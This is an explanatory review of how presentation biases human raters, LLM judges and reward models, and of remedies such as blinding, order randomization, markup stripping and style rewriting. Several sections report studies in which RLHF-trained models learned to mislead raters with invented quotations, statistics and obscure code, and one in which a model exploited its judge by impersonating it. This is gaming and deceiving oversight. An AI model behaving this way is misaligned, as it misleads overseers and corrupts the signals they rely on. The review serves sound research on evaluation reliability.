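# Reducing graders' reliance on presentation when they judge whether an answer is correct

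## How presentation sways graders, and what counts as a remedy

Developers of language models depend on graders, which are people or programs that judge whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. Three kinds are common. Human raters are people who grade answers themselves. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. A reward model is trained on human preferences to give each answer a single score, which developers use to train other models. All three respond partly to presentation. A long, fluent answer with headings, bold type and a list of references can get a better grade than a plain one with the same content, and a well-presented wrong answer can pass as a right one. A surface cue is any feature of presentation that can change a grade without bearing on correctness.

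Raters' stated priorities are a poor guide to what moves their grades. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 models. Before rating anything, participants put factual, informative answers near the top of their priorities, with an average score of 88.7 out of 100. Yet their ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey never asked about, as with text measures designed to match the stated priorities. This does not prove that people ignore content, because the text measures are crude and participants did favour models that other raters perceived as strong on the qualities those participants valued.

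A grader can grade answers one at a time or choose the better of two answers to the same question (pairwise comparison). When both answers are wrong, a pairwise grader must still choose one, and its choice will depend largely on presentation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model against an LLM judge and found that the model exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it graded a single solution.

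Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can pass graders' errors on to the language model. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps. People give feedback on a model's answers, developers train a reward model to generalize that feedback, and developers then adjust the language model to score highly. No step checks the answers against the truth. If raters accept confident wrong answers, the reward model learns to score them well, and the language model learns to write them. The method remains in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, includes a training stage against a learned reward model and cautions that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

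### An experiment on human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with paid raters. They used two tasks for which the correct verdict was known independently of the raters. In QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

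The models were small, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on this kind of answer and argument, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' outputs. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This was a reasonable substitute for their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters.

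Then 35 readers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. In the table of results, approval is the share of all outputs that raters accepted, the error rate is the share of verdicts that were wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted.

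| Task and reward | Approval, change in points | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three settings, so the increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points in the false positive rate. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the increases. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose and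 false positives grew far less.

Many of the changes in the outputs went beyond length and formatting. The reading model made up more believable quotations and statistics, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters gave up on reading it and relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program was also wrong and failed the rater's first test, but it passed 58.3% of the full set.

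The reading half of the study has a serious flaw. For their ICLR Blogposts post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training cut the stories down to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the questions then lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward models never saw the story. Under these conditions, the model could only learn to sound right. With Llama 3.1, full stories and room to reason before answering, the same kind of training on Chatbot Arena preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When the critics shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

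*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long text. The reply is partly convincing as a description of hurried rating, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions. The critics are milder about the programming experiment. Training cut about a third of the prompts short, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The finding that time-limited people accepted many more wrong answers from these particular models still stands, but it is unclear how far ordinary RLHF produces such models.

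The critics did not repeat the human part with newer models, and nobody else appears to have done so. Later work uses LLM judges instead of human raters. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model answer school arithmetic problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working. When the model could show its working, acceptance exceeded accuracy by a smaller margin, between 9 and 13 percentage points. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models in twelve pairings with judges. Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points. One accepted solution was correct until it added 5,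 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41. Even rewarding the smaller model for correct answers brought no detectable gain, so the judges did not cause that model's flat accuracy.

When Kenton and colleagues trained a much larger model on competition mathematics against a weaker judge, reward rose while accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained commentary that impersonated the judge. Stronger judges seem to help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models severely exploited judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, while answers improved under judges that reasoned first. However, the study measured answer quality with another language model rather than an answer key.

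### Stricter is not the same as more accurate

A falling false positive rate looks like success, but a grader can achieve it by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics for describing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates the two possibilities. Discrimination is how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones. Response bias is its general readiness to accept or reject, whatever the answer. Let H be the share of right answers that the grader accepts and F the false positive rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

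d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination and is zero when a grader is guessing. The second, the criterion c, measures response bias and is negative when a grader leans towards accepting answers.

Before any remedy, a grader judges 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and accepts 54 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Its hit rate (H) is 0.9 and its false-alarm rate (F) is 0.5, so d′ is 1.28. Remedy A makes the grader stricter, and remedy B makes it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

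| | Right accepted (of 60) | Wrong accepted (of 40) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 54 | 20 | 74% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Remedy A | 42 | 10 | 72% | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Remedy B | 54 | 10 | 84% | 1.96 | −0.30 |

Both remedies halve the false positives, from 20 to 10. Remedy A also makes the grader reject twelve right answers it used to accept, so overall accuracy falls slightly. Only B makes the grader better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under A, d′ drops from 1.28 to 1.20, but with a hundred answers the standard error is about 0.3, so the drop by itself is not evidence that the grader discriminates worse.

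The choice of measure can matter too. Zhou defines discrimination more simply, as H minus F. On that measure the grader starts at 0.40 and scores 0.45 under A and 0.65 under B, so A seems to help a little. Under A, 81% of the answers the grader accepts are right, up from 73%. A user who needs accepted answers to be right and can tolerate losing some correct ones might choose A, though telling a grader to be harsh can have the same effect.

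A harsh judge can also train a model to withhold answers it knows. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused 98% of new questions of that type. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" as a reply, the model answered 94% of those questions correctly, so it had not lost the knowledge.

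Language models roughly fit this division. *Represented but misread* (2026) manipulated response bias in models' judgments and found that the criterion moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, while d′ moved reliably in three. Surface cues can act the same way. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) attached plausible explanations to answers shown to 14 judges of text and images. The judges rejected wrong answers less often, by 12.5 to 13.8 points, but they also rejected right answers less often, so accuracy fell by less than two points. For one judge, Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose. Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

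In the rater experiment's reading task with the task-specific reward model, the error rate after RLHF was 58.5%, worse than chance. If about half the answers were right, as the near-chance accuracy suggests, greater readiness to accept answers cannot produce that figure; the raters must have lost discrimination, accepting wrong answers more often than right ones. Discrimination is already weak when people have only an explanation to go on. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured it by AUC, roughly the chance that a grader rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Participants who read models' default explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60.

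### Three goals that studies run together

Many studies claim to have made grading less biased, but they mean different things by it. Some aim only to shrink the effect of a cue. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures this effect with a Bias Sensitivity Rate, the share of a judge's initially correct verdicts that become wrong once the experimenter adds a misleading cue. A low rate is desirable, but it doesn't show that the judge is accurate. A judge that always picked the answer on the left would have a rate of zero, yet it would be right only half the time on a balanced test. The paper therefore reports accuracy separately.

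Other studies try to make graders agree more closely with human preference. Such agreement is useful to a developer who wants to predict which answers users will like, but it is a bad proxy for correctness, because people also respond to surface cues, and a grader can agree with them more by responding to the same cues. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, even though misleading language had become more frequent.

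The third goal is more accurate verdicts on correctness. To measure it, a researcher needs answers whose correctness has been independently established, and must report how often graders accept the right ones and how often they accept the wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) does this for people who read different kinds of explanation, so it can show whether a format helps them tell right answers from wrong ones or only raises their trust. Evidence for either of the other goals is at best indirect evidence for this one.

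### Four kinds of remedy, and how to count their cost

Some remedies hide the cue from the grader by removing the author's name, stripping the bold type or rewriting both answers in one style. This works if the cue carries no information about correctness and nothing else reveals it. Hiding a distracting cue can help the grader tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but it cannot expose an error in the substance. Zhou found that the wrong answers that graders accepted after training had bad arithmetic but were cleanly laid out and shorter on average than before training. Stripping the format would have left them just as convincing.

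Other remedies let the grader see everything and correct the score afterwards. An analyst estimates how much a cue such as length adds to the grade and subtracts it, or builds a penalty into the training of a reward model, since these models are known to favor long answers. But an answer is sometimes long because it is complete. Overcorrection occurs when the adjustment takes away credit that such an answer earned, so that the grader marks down long answers that are correct.

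Another group of remedies improves the evidence graders have or the procedure they follow. The grader gets quotations from a source, a reference answer or a list of criteria, or has to solve the problem before looking at the answer being graded. These remedies target discrimination most directly, because they give the grader something other than plausibility to judge by. They depend on the grader using what it gets. If a rater takes the number of references as a sign of quality without opening any of them, the references become another surface cue.

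The last kind of remedy replaces the grader with a mechanical check, such as a set of program tests or a proof checker. Fluent prose doesn't affect the result, but the check covers only what its author thought to specify. A wrong answer can therefore pass an incomplete check, as did the program that passed all its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

Cost per verdict is the rater time, model calls or money that one grading decision takes. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a verdict on a reading question and paid $3 if it was correct and $1.50 if not. For a verdict on a program, they allowed up to ten minutes and paid between $1 and $9. Their human study took 150 hours in total. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight independent verdicts from their judge on every answer, so each grade took eight model calls. Cost per verdict also includes preparation, divided among the verdicts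 that follow. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, had each of them judge ten practice items, and ended up with 35 readers and ten programmers.

Which of these remedies a developer can use depends on how many answers need grading. The task-specific reward model in the reading experiment was trained on 8,525 graded answers. At three minutes each, grading that many would take about 426 hours. A remedy that doubles grading time may be practical for a test of 250 questions but not for training data. Extra time also doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an experiment on people checking claims, found a correlation of 0.099 between the time they took and their accuracy.

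## Hiding who wrote an answer and which came first

Blinding means keeping a piece of information from the grader. The simplest form is name blinding, which removes the label that identifies the person or model behind an answer. It takes almost no rater time and requires no model calls. Style blinding rewrites the answer so that habits of wording don't reveal its author. Position blinding applies to pairwise comparison, where a grader may favor whichever answer comes first. A developer can't hide the order, because the grader has to read one answer before the other, but can randomize it or show the pair in both orders.

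Blinding can only correct errors that come from the order of the answers or from knowing or guessing the author. It doesn't remove fluency, length or confidence. An invented statistic is just as believable without its author's name or when it appears on the other side of the screen, and a language model that rewrites a fluent answer will usually produce another fluent one.

### Names and human graders

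Some of the best evidence on name blinding comes from academic peer review. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared single-blind review, where reviewers know who wrote a paper, with double-blind review, where they don't, at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two equal groups and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. Only the single-blind group saw the authors' names and affiliations, which appeared on the reviewing site and not in the papers.

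The researchers used the double-blind reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality. They then estimated how much a well-known name or institution changed the odds that a single-blind reviewer would recommend the paper. A famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63, a top-50 university by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. A multiplier of 2.10 would raise a 20% chance of a recommendation to about 34%. The multiplier for papers with a female author was 0.78, which was not statistically significant.

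These estimates could be off in either direction. Two double-blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.38), so some of the apparent favoritism may be real quality that their scores missed. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names bid for fewer (19.9 on average, against 24.9) and favored top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have differed in their interest in a paper as well as in what they knew about its authors. On the other hand, Tomkins and colleagues think that giving anonymized papers to both groups may have made the effect look smaller than it is. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites a separate critique of the experiment's design and methods.

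Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Okike and colleagues that did not need to measure quality, because an orthopaedics journal sent every reviewer the same fabricated manuscript. Its listed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 people who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favorable. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a later field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that single-blind reviews favored more senior coauthors. But only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under single-blind and double-blind review, partly because reviewers' ratings are noisy under both.

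Hiding names can also make reviewers disagree more. This happened in a study described in Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), and prestige bias fell less than the researchers had hoped. Reviewers who all favor famous authors will agree with one another for a reason unrelated to the paper, so more disagreement need not mean worse judgment. But these experiments had no independent record of which papers were sound, so they don't show whether reviewers get better at telling good papers from bad ones.

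People who mark students' work are also influenced by what they know about the student. In 2013, Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte found that psychology lecturers and teaching assistants gave a student's written work 4.2 more points after watching her give a good talk on another subject than after a poor one. *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* (2014) repeated the experiment with 159 graders from more than 60 disciplines and added a group that saw no talk. All the graders marked the same short email, which contained spelling mistakes, and were told to assume that the content was fine and mark only the writing.

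The gap this time was 3.4 points out of 100, or 0.36 standard deviations. If marks follow a normal curve, a random grader who saw the good talk would give a higher mark than a random grader who saw the poor one about 60% of the time. The gap was significant only after the researchers had moved three outlying marks closer to the rest. Graders who saw no talk gave marks in between, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group, so the benefit of anonymity is inferred from the gap between the good and poor talks. *Bias in grading*, which pooled 20 experiments with 1,935 graders, found an average effect of the same size, 0.36, for irrelevant information such as a student's ethnicity, attractiveness or earlier work.

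Chatbot Arena, the site whose visitors' preferences trained one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, hides which language model wrote each answer until the visitor has voted (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). A visitor types any question, gets answers from two models, and can keep chatting before voting for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Because a model may mention its own name, the operators use keywords to filter out conversations that name a model or its developer, but this filter can't detect a visitor who recognizes a model by its style. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes.

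### Self-preference in LLM judges

An LLM judge shows self-preference when it favors its own answers over other models' answers of equal or better quality. Removing names doesn't prevent this. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, gave five judges unlabelled pairs of answers to questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues used. They analyzed the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, although that answer was right in only 66%. The researchers also asked the judges, in a separate prompt, which answer was their own. When a judge's own answer was wrong, recognizing it and preferring it were correlated at 0.63.

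The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges recognized their own answers less often, and more often chose the rival's answer when it was correct. The same edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so the edits making the answers worse doesn't explain the improvement. Rewriting programs in a different idiom had a similar effect.

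A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the competing answer so that both answers had the judge's style, increased both self-recognition and mistaken self-preference. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Blinding can't remove this kind of preference, because a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had more success when a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers in a new style. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave them. Rewriting in what they called an attractive style lowered this figure from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, both pre-trained models without the further training that turns a model into an assistant.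 For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had that training, a humorous style lowered it from 8.4% to 5.9%.

The test used 500 questions, so the larger Llama's improvement amounts to about ten comparisons and could be chance, while the smaller model's amounts to almost 60. The panel judged helpfulness rather than correctness, and it agreed with human raters on 74 of 100 sampled pairs. To check that rewriting preserved the content, the researchers compared numerical representations of the texts before and after. This check could easily miss a changed figure or a dropped "not", which matters a great deal when grading correctness. Rewriting also adds model calls to every comparison.

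Some of what these studies measure may have nothing to do with authorship. A judge that got a question wrong is probably unsure which of two answers is right, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, authorship makes no difference.

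On QuALITY, Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5%, which was 7.6 points less than it gave other models'. About half of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined remained statistically significant, and some of those effects were large. On open-ended questions, Gemma-2-9B still favored its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. Hiding authorship can at best remove a judge's extra preference for its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. A judge that picks its own wrong answer because it can't tell which is right will make similar mistakes with anyone's answers.

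### Random order, averaging and the tie rule

Zheng and colleagues and Peiyi Wang and colleagues drew attention to position bias in LLM judges in 2023, and developers now commonly handle it in three ways. With random order, the judge sees each pair of answers once, in an order chosen at random. Over many comparisons this favors neither model, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. With averaging, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the answer with the higher average probability wins. Chen and colleagues did this wherever they could read a judge's probabilities. The tie rule also uses both orders, but declares a tie unless the two verdicts agree.

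Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer, in both orders. It picks the right answer both times in 60 pairs, the wrong answer both times in 10, and whichever answer comes first in the other 30. The judge would get 90 pairs right if the right answer always came first, but only 60 if it always came second.

The judge's probabilities can still contain useful information about those 30 pairs. Suppose that in 20 of them, the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. These average 0.65, so averaging picks the right answer. In the other 10, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.35, so averaging picks the wrong answer.

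| Procedure | Judge calls | Right | Wrong | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected result) | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Averaging over both orders | 200 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Tie rule | 200 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The tie rule cancels the position bias, because the 30 pairs that depend on order no longer count for whichever answer came first. It also leaves the fewest wrong verdicts. But it gives no right verdicts on those 30 pairs, where random order would give 15 on average and averaging gives 20. The judge's score depends on how ties are counted. It is right on 86% of the 70 pairs with a verdict, but its accuracy is 60% if a tie counts as a failure to find the right answer. If a tie counts as half a point, the score is 75, which random order also gives on average, but with more luck involved.

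*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that the tie rule lowered all five judges' scores by between 1.5 and 11.1 points on questions that paired a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one.

Recent measurements of position bias seem to contradict each other. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answers shown to three commercial models, Claude-3.5-Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus, and more than 45% of each model's verdicts changed. A year later, Soumik reported a bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 and suggested that judges had improved since the early studies.

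However, the tests were different. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, let them declare a tie, and measured how much more often they chose the first answer than the second. Chen and colleagues' judges compared different answers and had to choose one. A judge may call identical answers a tie and still change its verdict on two answers of similar quality when their order is swapped. Soumik's data are consistent with this, since the tie rule produced ties in 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons on ordinary questions. A low score on identical answers is therefore a poor reason to stop randomizing the order, and it doesn't establish how much judges have improved since 2023.

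Randomizing the order adds no calls, while averaging and the tie rule double the number of calls. With human raters, a different person also has to judge the second order, because the first will remember the pair.

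## Removing or neutralizing formatting before grading

Hiding the author and randomizing the order of answers don't change an answer's headings, bold type or tables. Developers can delete the formatting (markup stripping), have a language model rewrite every answer in the same format and tone (uniform-style rewriting), or tell the grader to ignore formatting. Soumik found that four of five LLM judges preferred formatted text more often than two human annotators did. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform or telling judges to disregard it, but tested neither.

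### Deleting the markup

Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, which marks headings with number signs and bold type with asterisks. A program can strip this formatting without calling a model by deleting the marks, removing emoji, and turning bullet points into ordinary lines. The simplest programs use regular expressions (search patterns for text), but *MDEval* (2025), a test of how well models use Markdown, warns that these patterns make mistakes because Markdown has several variants. Asterisks can also be multiplication signs, so a pattern that treats the text between two asterisks as emphasis turns `2*3*4 = 24` into `234 = 24`, which puts a false equation in a correct answer.

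Formatting carries content if removing it would make two answers with different meanings identical. Bold type on a key phrase rarely carries content in this sense, but indentation in Python code does. Suppose a program adds up 1, 2 and 3 in a loop, and its last line prints the total. If that line is outside the loop, the program prints 6. If it is indented inside the loop, the program prints 1, 3 and 6. Without indentation, the two programs are identical, and the grader can't tell which one the model wrote.

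Tables cause a similar problem. A table of maximum daily doses might have one column for adults and one for children, with drug B's adult cell empty and its child cell containing 200 mg. Flattening the table into running text turns the entry into "Drug B 200 mg", and nothing shows that the dose is for children. Removing emoji can also lose information, since a comparison table may use a tick or a cross as the whole content of a cell.

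A safer program for removing formatting leaves code and formulas alone and turns each table cell into a sentence that repeats its row and column headings. This keeps the content, but a grader will find twenty such sentences harder to check than a table. Human raters may also need section headings to navigate a long answer, especially if they have only three minutes, as Wen and colleagues' readers did.

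Researchers can check a method for stripping formatting by comparing answers before and after. For *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, so they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then produce plain versions by deleting only the markup. A program confirmed that no markup remained, and a manual check of 50 random pairs found no change in meaning. With only 50 pairs checked, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

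Stripping formatting can also help when a program compares an answer with the correct one character by character, because the program might reject "cat" in bold type. *WordPolo* (2026), a word-guessing test for language models, includes a check for this problem. With the markup removed, the share of words guessed fell from 16% to 10% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 12% to 8% for Qwen 3. These drops are three and two fewer successes in 50 attempts each and may be due to chance, but the results give no sign that correct guesses had been rejected because of their formatting.

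### Rewriting every answer in one style

Rewriting goes further than stripping because it also changes wording and layout. The developer chooses a target style, has a language model convert each answer to it, checks that the content hasn't changed, and gives the grader only the converted text. Chen and colleagues used the same method to hide authorship.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on students' mathematics. A model rewrote each solution by converting formulas to standard notation, labeling the steps, and replacing informal language with textbook phrasing. Its instructions were to keep every error, gap, shortcut and wrong answer. The model received the solution without the problem, so it was less able to solve the problem itself and fix the student's mistakes. However, the instructions also required the model to replace vague expressions with precise mathematical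 language. A student may be vague because they don't know the precise claim, and if the rewriter supplies it, the student gets credit for knowledge they didn't show.

A rewriter can also drop a hedge that the answer needs. "The painting is probably by Vermeer" may be a correct answer when most but not all experts accept the attribution. If the rewriter cuts "probably" to make the sentence plainer, the sentence becomes a claim that the evidence doesn't support, and the grader may reject it.

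The rewriter may also silently correct a mistake. In one problem used in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the task is to find how many fruits he has. A wrong solution takes 45% of 200, treats the result, 90, as the number of pears, and gets 290 fruits instead of 490. If a rewriting model changes the number of pears to 290 and the total to 490, the grader will correctly accept the rewritten solution even though the original was wrong. If the rewriter corrects 5% of wrong answers in this way, even a perfect grader will have a false positive rate of 5%.

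In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) carefully tested a rewriter on consumer complaints rather than on answers to be graded. Models had already rewritten the complaints, which were about US financial companies, in the voices of people of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. GPT-4o-mini then converted them to one plain, polite style, and a model decided what remedy each customer should get.

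Two other language models, which weren't shown the decisions, compared texts before and after rewriting. They listed every factual difference, including changes in negation and certainty, and judged whether it could affect the remedy. At least one model flagged an estimated 6.5% of the uniform-style rewrites, but both flagged only 0.2%, so the true rate of harmful changes is uncertain. To test the models, Priest also gave them complaints with deliberately altered facts. One caught 98% of the alterations and the other 99%. But these were large changes, such as adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss, so the test doesn't show that the models would detect smaller ones, such as a missing "probably".

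Priest also measured whether the facts still affected the decision, using complaints that had a stronger and a weaker version. After rewriting, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on the two versions was 99% as large as before. A developer can adapt this check to grading by planting known errors in correct answers, rewriting the answers, and counting how many errors survive. As a first screen, a program can compare the numbers, negations and hedges in the original and rewritten answers. The rewriting model is probably more likely to silently correct errors in grading than in Priest's study, because it can work out the right answer to a mathematics problem but can't check what happened to a customer.

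The uniform style reduced GPT-4o-mini's average differences by 94% between education levels and 87% between social classes. With another decision model, Jev, it overcorrected, reversing the differences by age and education. Neither model's decisions on individual complaints became clearly more consistent. Priest suggests that this is because the model may also react to the new wording that a rewrite introduces. Rewriting answers before grading might likewise remove a style's average advantage without making individual verdicts more dependable.

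Rewriting requires one extra model call per answer, plus the calls or reading time needed to check a sample. If a judge grades each answer once, on its own, the number of calls doubles. In pairwise comparison, the proportional increase in calls can be smaller because the developer can reuse each rewrite. If 20 models answer 500 questions and a judge compares every pair once, there are 95,000 comparisons but only 10,000 answers to rewrite.

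### The style-transfer test in RealMath-Eval

Mao and colleagues collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school exam problems and converted them to text. LLM judges scored the transcripts using a reference answer and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly in 37.7% of cases and was off by at least two points in 28.7%. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two human scores never differed by two points or more.

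To test whether untidy presentation was causing the errors, the researchers took 72 solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points, rewrote them in the standard format, and had the judge grade them again. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 (88.9%). Its scores for the other eight came closer to the expert's, and two matched exactly.

Most of these errors therefore seem to have causes other than style. In one exam answer, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x. The expert gave 2 points out of 14 because the marking scheme allowed little credit for work that depended on the mistake. Gemini also identified the mistake, but gave credit for the later steps and awarded 11 points. Neater notation would not settle how much credit those steps deserve.

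Because all 72 solutions in the test began as failures, the failure rate could only stay the same or fall. If the judge's scores vary between runs, some solutions would have come within two points on a second grading without any rewriting. Mao and colleagues don't report regrading the originals, so the eight improvements may have nothing to do with style. The test also leaves out the solutions that the judge had graded well or missed by only one point. Rewriting might have improved some of those scores and worsened others, so its effect on overall accuracy is unknown. Mao and colleagues also don't report checking whether the rewrites preserved the students' work.

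Another limitation is that the test added polish to the solutions. In all four misgraded solutions that the paper describes in detail, Gemini graded too generously. If polished presentation raises scores, polishing these solutions should make its grades even more generous. The test is useful evidence that untidiness wasn't the main reason for the judge's errors, but it can't show whether removing polish from a wrong answer would help a judge reject it.

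### Telling the grader to ignore formatting

Telling graders to ignore formatting takes little effort and can't alter the answer. Mao and colleagues' prompt told judges to focus on mathematical understanding rather than formatting, but it also listed clear presentation among the grading criteria. Every version of the prompt they printed contained both, so their results don't show whether the instruction helped.

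Yin and colleagues tested whether warning judges about formatting helps them choose the right solution. They took 500 pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. A language model added headings, typeset formulas and a boxed final answer to the wrong solution and put the right one in plain text. The standard prompt told judges to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias. A second prompt added a warning that judges tend to favor professional-looking solutions and that "a beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong", and told them not to penalize plain solutions. In a third condition, self-critique, the judge reviewed its first verdict for formatting bias and then decided again. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right solution.

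| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning lowered accuracy by two to four verdicts out of 500, which could easily be chance. A similar warning raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8% when the wrong answers contained invented citations, so there may have been little formatting bias to correct. Yin and colleagues didn't test the same pairs without the added polish, so it is unclear how many of the judges' errors came from formatting rather than ordinary mistakes in mathematics.

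Self-critique gained the three judges 4, 10 and 22 verdicts, but required two more model calls per comparison. Some of this gain may come from looking at the mathematics again, though a second look didn't always help. All three judges became less accurate than with the standard prompt when a separate model trained to detect other biases wrote the critique.

The design also cannot detect overcorrection, because every wrong solution was polished and every right one was plain. A judge that always chose the plainer solution would score 100%. To show that an instruction improves judgment, a test also needs pairs in which the right solution is the polished one.

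### Accuracy or preference

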